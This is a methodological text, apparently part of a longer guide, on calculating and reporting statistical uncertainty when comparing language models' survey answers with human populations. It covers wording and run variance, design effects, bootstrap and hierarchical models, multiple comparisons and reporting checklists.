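The opposite wording also lets a researcher estimate the agreement habit. Suppose a model rates "abortion can be justified" at 9 on a scale of 1 to 10 and "abortion can never be justified" at 6. If its position on the first statement is $v$ and its habit adds $h$ to every rating, then $v + h = 9$ and $(11 - v) + h = 6$, so $v = 7$ and $h = 2$. But the human average still includes whatever habit people have, so a fair comparison of the model with people also needs a split-ballot experiment on people with both wordings.

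## Calculating and reporting the uncertainty

A standard error covers only the errors that would vary if the researcher repeated the study. It leaves out the effect of answering habits, which push a score in one direction. When a researcher compares a model with a population, the errors that vary come from five sources.

| Source | What would change in a repeat of the study | What reduces the error |
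|---|---|---|
| People | who happened to be in the sample | more respondents |
| Survey design | which places the sample covered, and who got large weights | more places with fewer people in each, more equal weights |
| Runs | the answers the model happened to give | more runs |
| Wordings | which paraphrases the researcher used | more wordings |
| Items | which questions make up the index | more questions |

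Whether the calculation should include variation across wordings and items depends on the claim. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published guidance on this choice in February 2026. Its *New Report* separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The two estimates tend to be close, but the second has a wider interval because a different set of questions would have given a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the fixed set but not for all similar questions.

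Researchers can treat the ten items as fixed when they report a model's position on the cultural map. If they claim that the model is more secular than Swedes on whatever questions one might ask, the uncertainty they report has to include the error from the choice of items. They should usually treat wordings as a sample, since few of them care about one particular phrasing.

### The error in the survey mean

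To find the standard error of a weighted survey mean $\bar{x}_w$, multiply each respondent's distance from the mean by the respondent's weight, and add up the results within each sampling unit $g$ before squaring:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sum_g \left(\sum_{i \in g} w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_w)\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

Suppose a survey interviews two people in each of two villages, all with a weight of 1. Both people in the first village score one point above the mean, and both in the second score one point below. The village totals are 2 and −2, so $SE^2 = 8/16 = 0.5$. If we ignored the villages and squared each person's distance separately, we would get $4/16 = 0.25$. The design effect is 2, so the effective sample size is two. (Survey software also multiplies by $G/(G-1)$ for $G$ sampling units, which matters when there are few.)

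Unequal weights raise the variance even without clusters, by a factor of roughly $n\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. If half the respondents count three times as much as the other half, the factor is 1.25. With ten people per sampling unit and 5% of the variance between units, Kish's formula for clusters gives 1.45. Multiplying the two gives a rough design effect of 1.81, so a sample of 1,200 would be as precise as a simple random sample of about 660. The design effect also differs between questions in the same survey, because neighbours may be more alike in religion than in happiness. If the public data file doesn't identify the sampling units, the researcher can try several plausible design effects and show whether the conclusion changes.

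The choice of weights also determines which population the mean describes. Wightman and colleagues used weights that correct each national sample in the European Social Survey, but not those that scale each country to its population, because they didn't want large countries to dominate. As a result, Italy, with 2,865 respondents, counts about four times as much as Cyprus, with 685. Averaging the country means instead would count every country equally.

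Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same formula, with equal weights, to questions in tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. With the passages as clusters, the standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. Squaring this gives a design effect of 9.3, so the test is worth about 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. (A paper about a statistics library, *evalci* (2026), cites Miller's threefold increase as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. In Miller's data it comes from different questions that share a passage.)

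### A worked case

In a hypothetical study, a model averages 0.62 on an index from 0 to 1, over eight prompt wordings with 25 runs each. The shifts caused by wording have a standard deviation of 0.06, and runs of the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.10. A survey of 1,500 people has a mean of 0.57, a standard deviation of 0.18 and a design effect of 1.5. These figures are enough to test whether the gap of 0.05 could be due to chance.

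Independent errors combine by adding their variances, and the model's part follows the formula for wordings and runs from the wording experiments.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings | $0.06^2/8$ | 0.000450 | 85% |
| Runs | $0.10^2/200$ | 0.000050 | 9% |
| People | $0.18^2/1500$ | 0.000022 | 4% |
| Survey design | half the line above | 0.000011 | 2% |
| Total | | 0.000532 | |

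The standard error is $\sqrt{0.000532} \approx 0.023$, so $t = 0.05/0.023 \approx 2.2$. To choose the right multiplier for the interval, we also need the degrees of freedom. With $V_m$ for the variance of the model's mean and $V_h$ for that of the human mean, Welch's approximation is

$$\nu = \frac{(V_m + V_h)^2}{V_m^2/(M-1) + V_h^2/(n-1)}$$

where $M$ is the number of wordings and $n$ the number of people. This gives about 8, because almost all the uncertainty comes from eight wordings. The multiplier is then 2.31 instead of the usual 1.96, the 95% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.103, and the p-value is about 0.06.

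Treating the 200 runs as independent and ignoring the design effect would give z = 5.3 and a p-value of about one in eight million. The next table shows how much each shortcut contributes to this error.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 0.0231 | −0.003 to 0.103 |
| Design effect ignored | 0.0228 | −0.003 to 0.103 |
| Human mean treated as exact | 0.0224 | −0.003 to 0.103 |
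| Multiplier of 1.96 | 0.0231 | 0.005 to 0.095 |
| All runs treated as independent | 0.0100 | 0.030 to 0.070 |
| The same, and design effect ignored | 0.0095 | 0.031 to 0.069 |

Nearly all the error in the calculated uncertainty comes from treating the runs as independent. The survey's design has almost no effect here, but it would matter if the researcher had tested hundreds of wordings or interviewed 100 people instead of 1,500.

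The z of 5.3 is nearly correct for a narrower claim. If the claim covers only these eight wordings, the first line of the variance table no longer applies and the gap is 5.5 standard errors. If the claim instead covers any questions that might measure the same value, and the gap varies across the index's ten items with a standard deviation of 0.15, the items add $0.15^2/10 = 0.00225$ to the variance. The standard error rises to 0.053 and $t$ falls below 1. The same answers can therefore give overwhelming, borderline or almost no evidence of a difference, depending on what the researcher claims.

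An equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which runs from 0.007 to 0.093, so the model is equivalent to the population within a margin of 0.10 but not within 0.05. The model's score would also be ordinary for an individual person. If people's scores are normally distributed, it falls near the 61st percentile, and the ends of the 95% interval for the gap correspond to the 49th and 72nd percentiles.

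If the researcher had instead collected the 200 answers using 40 wordings with five runs each, the standard error would fall to 0.013 and the 95% interval would run from 0.024 to 0.076. Because this interval excludes zero and lies within 0.10, the researcher could conclude that there is a difference and that it is smaller than 0.10. The researcher still could not establish equivalence within 0.05, because when the estimated gap is exactly 0.05, half the interval lies outside that margin however much data the researcher collects.

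Miller gives a formula for planning the size of a study. In his example, a test needs about 730 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points between two models 80% of the time. (Miller prints 969, because he puts the variance of the difference at 1/9 where his own figures give 1/12.) The version of the formula for a survey comparison gives the number of wordings:

$$M \approx \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R}{\delta^2/7.85 - V_h}$$

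Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the wording shifts, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single runs, $R$ is the number of runs per wording and $\delta$ is the gap to detect. The constant is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, for a 5% test with 80% power. To detect a gap of 0.05 in the invented study with five runs per wording, the researcher needs about 20 wordings (22 after allowing for the t-distribution). The original design, with eight wordings, would detect a true gap of that size slightly less than half the time. At $\delta = 0.016$, the denominator is zero, so the survey is too small to detect such a gap reliably, however many wordings or runs the researcher adds.

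### When there are few wordings or runs

Miller bases his intervals on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values is roughly normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 tests with known true scores, each with 3 to 100 questions that a model gets right or wrong. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

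The failure is most obvious when all the answers are the same, because the usual interval then has no width. For yes-or-no answers, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval from 1927:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a model's answer is yes in all 20 runs, the Wilson interval for its yes rate is 0.84 to 1 (with $z = 1.96$). A Bayesian interval that assumes every yes rate was equally likely before the runs gives almost the same range.

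The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian intervals assume, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones, though their advantage was less certain. The usual intervals were also at a disadvantage because they used the normal multiplier of 1.96 even with three questions, where Student's t-distribution would give 4.30. So the results aren't evidence against using a t-interval for an index score that varies continuously.

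Miller's clustered formula understates the uncertainty when there are only a handful of wordings. In the invented study, with each wording as a cluster, it gives a standard error of 0.0209 for the model's mean instead of 0.0224, because it divides by eight where an unbiased estimate of the variance divides by seven. With the survey's error added and a multiplier of 1.96, the interval for the gap runs from 0.008 to 0.092, which excludes zero. Intervals constructed this way would contain the true gap only about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Miller recommends the formula for tests with many questions, and his examples have hundreds of clusters.

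### Resampling every level

Formulas exist for the uncertainty of a mean, but not for that of every statistic researchers compute from survey answers. A joint bootstrap, which resamples both the people and the model's answers, works for many of them.

Wightman and colleagues added such a check to their comparison of ten models with 50,116 Europeans. In each of 5,000 rounds, they resampled each model's 20 answers to every question and took the new majority answer. They dropped any question on which at least one model's new majority answer was a refusal, which left 41 to 45 questions, and then resampled the respondents. The table below gives the 95% intervals for five models' average agreement with people. The last column counts the questions, out of 45, on which the model's majority answer changed at least once in 200 resamples.

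| Model | People resampled | People and answers resampled | Unstable majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.7074 to 0.7085 | 0.7040 to 0.7120 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7024 to 0.7034 | 0.6957 to 0.7104 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5809 to 0.5819 | 0.5689 to 0.5914 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.6104 to 0.6113 | 0.5900 to 0.6246 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.6079 to 0.6088 | 0.5936 to 0.6495 | 23 |

Including the models' own variation widens the intervals from about ±0.0005 to between ±0.004 and ±0.028. The two DeepSeek models differ clearly with the narrower intervals, but their wider intervals overlap almost completely. Leaving out this variation made the scores look up to 60 times as precise as they were.

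Some of the widening comes from the majority rule, not from the models. Suppose a model answers 3 in eleven runs and 4 in the other nine. The majority answer is 3, but in about a third of resamples it flips to 4, and the model's score on that question jumps. Scoring every run and averaging the scores would give a more stable result. The changing set of questions also adds to the width.

The differences between groups of people stayed stable throughout. When a resampled answer moves a model closer to Swedes, it often moves it closer to Bulgarians too, so much of the shift cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's score from the other's. Wightman and colleagues conclude that these differences are robust but that a model's absolute score means little. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question because shared variation cancels there too. If the two models' scores on individual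 questions vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

Leelawat and Griffin calculated intervals for the model's percentile among people by resampling the five people who played their detective game, the 37 questions and the five runs of each main model.

| Resampled | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| People | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
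| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

GPT-5 appears to be at the 93rd percentile or higher when only the people are resampled, and at the 86th or higher when everything is resampled. For GPT-4.1, the full interval covers nearly the entire range, so the estimate of the 53rd percentile is almost uninformative.

Even the full interval may be too optimistic. The published percentiles match a normal curve whose standard deviation was calculated by dividing by five, the number of people, instead of four. That understates the spread of human scores, and the curve also treats the five people's mean as exact. The single-case formula from the comparison with individuals corrects both problems and puts GPT-5 at about the 92nd percentile instead of the 98th. Resampling the five people can't fix this, because no resample contains anyone who scored higher than the best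 of the five.

A researcher who resamples at several levels also has to avoid counting the same noise twice. The average for each wording already contains the noise of its runs, so if the researcher resamples the wordings and then the runs within each one, that noise enters again. With 40 wordings and five runs in the invented study, this makes the model's standard error about 12% too large. It is usually better to resample only the outermost units and keep everything inside them together:

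1. Draw sampling units from the survey with replacement, within each region if the survey sampled regions separately, and keep all the people in each unit along with their weights.
2. Draw wordings with replacement, and keep all the runs of each one.
3. Calculate both means and the gap between them.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

With eight wordings this interval is still too narrow, for the same reason as Miller's formula, so the t-interval is the safer choice there. The European study's bootstrap also left out three of the five sources. It drew respondents one at a time, which ignores clustering, and it didn't resample wordings or items. (Questions dropped out only because of refusals.)

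### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model (also called a multilevel or mixed model) estimates all the sources at once. For item $i$, wording $j$ and run $k$, it might be

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + u_j + b_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's overall mean, $a_i$ is the shift for an item, $u_j$ the shift that a wording version causes on all items, $b_{ij}$ its extra effect on one item, and $e_{ijk}$ the noise of a run. The software estimates a variance for each kind of shift. For yes-or-no answers, the equation applies to the logarithm of the odds of a yes.

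When every wording has the same number of runs and no data are missing, a hierarchical model gives much the same answer as the formulas above. It becomes useful when the data are uneven, for instance when the AI model refuses some items under some wordings. A simple average then gives too much weight to the combinations of item and wording that produced answers, while the hierarchical model estimates separately how much each item and each wording shifts the result. It can't correct for refusals that depend on what the answer would have been.

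In simulations and in tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST found that hierarchical statistical models correctly estimated accuracy on the wider universe of questions, with less uncertainty than the existing methods. But they need more assumptions, and a common one is that the items behave like random draws from a single normal distribution. The ten items of the cultural map were not chosen at random, so a narrower interval for "secular values in general" would depend on an assumption that is probably false.

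The separate variances are useful in themselves because they show where more runs would help. Two reasoning tasks in NIST's data had the same average score, about 83%. On one, about small tables of data, models answered each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, about whether arguments are valid, scores differed less between questions, but answers to the same question varied more between runs. More runs would therefore help mainly with the second task. The same analysis of a pilot study would show a survey researcher whether to spend money on more runs or more wordings.

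With few wordings, the estimate of $\tau$ is imprecise. Eight wording averages with a standard deviation of 0.063 are consistent with a true $\tau$ anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.13. A Bayesian version of the model averages over this range instead of picking one value, so it gives wider intervals, much as the t-distribution does. In the clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The researcher must also state a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values of $\tau$ chosen before seeing the data. With eight wordings, the choice of prior can noticeably change the interval. Pilot data from similar questions are a good basis for the prior. Without such data, the researcher should report the result under two or three priors.

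### Many comparisons

A study with many indices, models or countries runs many tests, and some will be significant by chance. One standard correction, *Bonferroni*, divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Holm's* method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It compares the $k$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05k/m$, finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

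| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four of these five invented results are significant. One remains significant after the Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and all four after Benjamini-Hochberg. Any result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and both give the same protection against false positives, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an exploratory search for the indices on which a model stands out, where a few false leads do little harm.

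*evalci* reports that on one public leaderboard of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of tests to correct for depends on which comparisons the researcher makes. A ranking of 107 countries has 106 pairs of neighbours but 5,671 pairs in total, and a researcher who looks through the whole list for an interesting pair has in effect tested all 5,671.

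When one model is tested against many countries, the tests also share the model's error. Suppose that 20 countries have the same mean as the model, and that wording causes nearly all the uncertainty, as in the invented study. If the researcher happens to choose wordings that push the model's score well away from its average, nearly all 20 tests will be significant. Holm and Bonferroni remain valid here, but the significant results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

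### Which country is closest

Statements such as "the model is closest to Finland" rarely come with an interval, although a ranking can be much less certain than the scores it is based on. Suppose the model again scores 0.62, and countries A, B and C score 0.58, 0.60 and 0.65, each in a survey like the one above. B is closest to the model, at a distance of 0.02, followed by C at 0.03 and A at 0.04.

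A and B are both below the model. If $m$ is the model's score, the difference between their distances is $(m - A) - (m - B) = B - A$. The model's score cancels, so its error doesn't affect which of the two is closer. Only the survey errors count, and the difference of 0.02 is 2.5 standard errors. B and C are on opposite sides, where the difference is

$$(m - B) - (C - m) = 2m - B - C$$

Now the model's error counts twice. The difference is −0.01 with a standard error of 0.045, so the data say almost nothing about whether B or C is closer. (The first calculation assumes that the model's true score really is above both A and B. If it lay below 0.59, A would be the closest.)

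A joint bootstrap handles all these cases. In each round, the researcher recalculates the positions of the model and every country, and records which country is closest to the model. In this example, B would be closest in about half the rounds, C in 41% and A in 9%, so "closest to B or C" is a fairer summary than "closest to B". The same procedure works on a two-dimensional map. There, error in the model's position partly cancels when comparing its distances to countries in similar directions, and adds up when the countries are in opposite directions.

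The researcher can also give each country a range of possible ranks by testing whether each other country is closer to the model or further away than that country, with a correction for the number of tests. The country's best possible rank is one more than the number of countries that are significantly closer, and its worst is the total number of countries minus the number that are significantly further away. For example, if none of the other 106 countries is significantly closer than Finland and 80 are significantly further away, Finland's rank lies between 1 and 27.

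### What to report

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by the end of March 2026 on draft guidance for testing language models. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and keeping claims within a benchmark's intended scope. Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score, next to the number of questions and clusters. For a survey comparison, the equivalents are the numbers of runs and wordings. A comparison with people needs several more entries because the human data have their own errors.

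| Report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis, and whether wordings and items are fixed or a sample | using the standard error for a narrower claim than the one made |
| The survey wave, the weights and the effective sample size | comparing the model with whoever was interviewed, or overstating the precision of the human mean |
| The model version, settings and date of every run | mistaking a change in the model for a difference from people |
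| The full text of every prompt and the order of the options | presenting the effect of one phrasing as a value |
| The numbers of wordings and runs, and the variation between and within wordings | counting repeated runs as independent evidence |
| Refusals for each item, and the score with the lowest and highest possible answers | a score that depends on which questions the model skipped |
| The gap with a 95% interval and its degrees of freedom | reading a tiny p-value as a large difference, or relying on 1.96 with eight wordings |
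| The equivalence margin, fixed before the data came in | calling a non-significant result a match |
| The share of people who score further out than the model, with an interval | calling a model alien because it differs from an average |
| For a distance, the exact measure, its value under pure chance and a human-to-human baseline | mistaking sampling noise for a difference |
| Every comparison made, including those left out of the paper, and the correction used | presenting the luckiest of many tests as a finding |
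| How often each country came out closest when resampled | naming one closest country when several are equally plausible |
| The answers to each item in every run | leaving other researchers unable to check any of the above |
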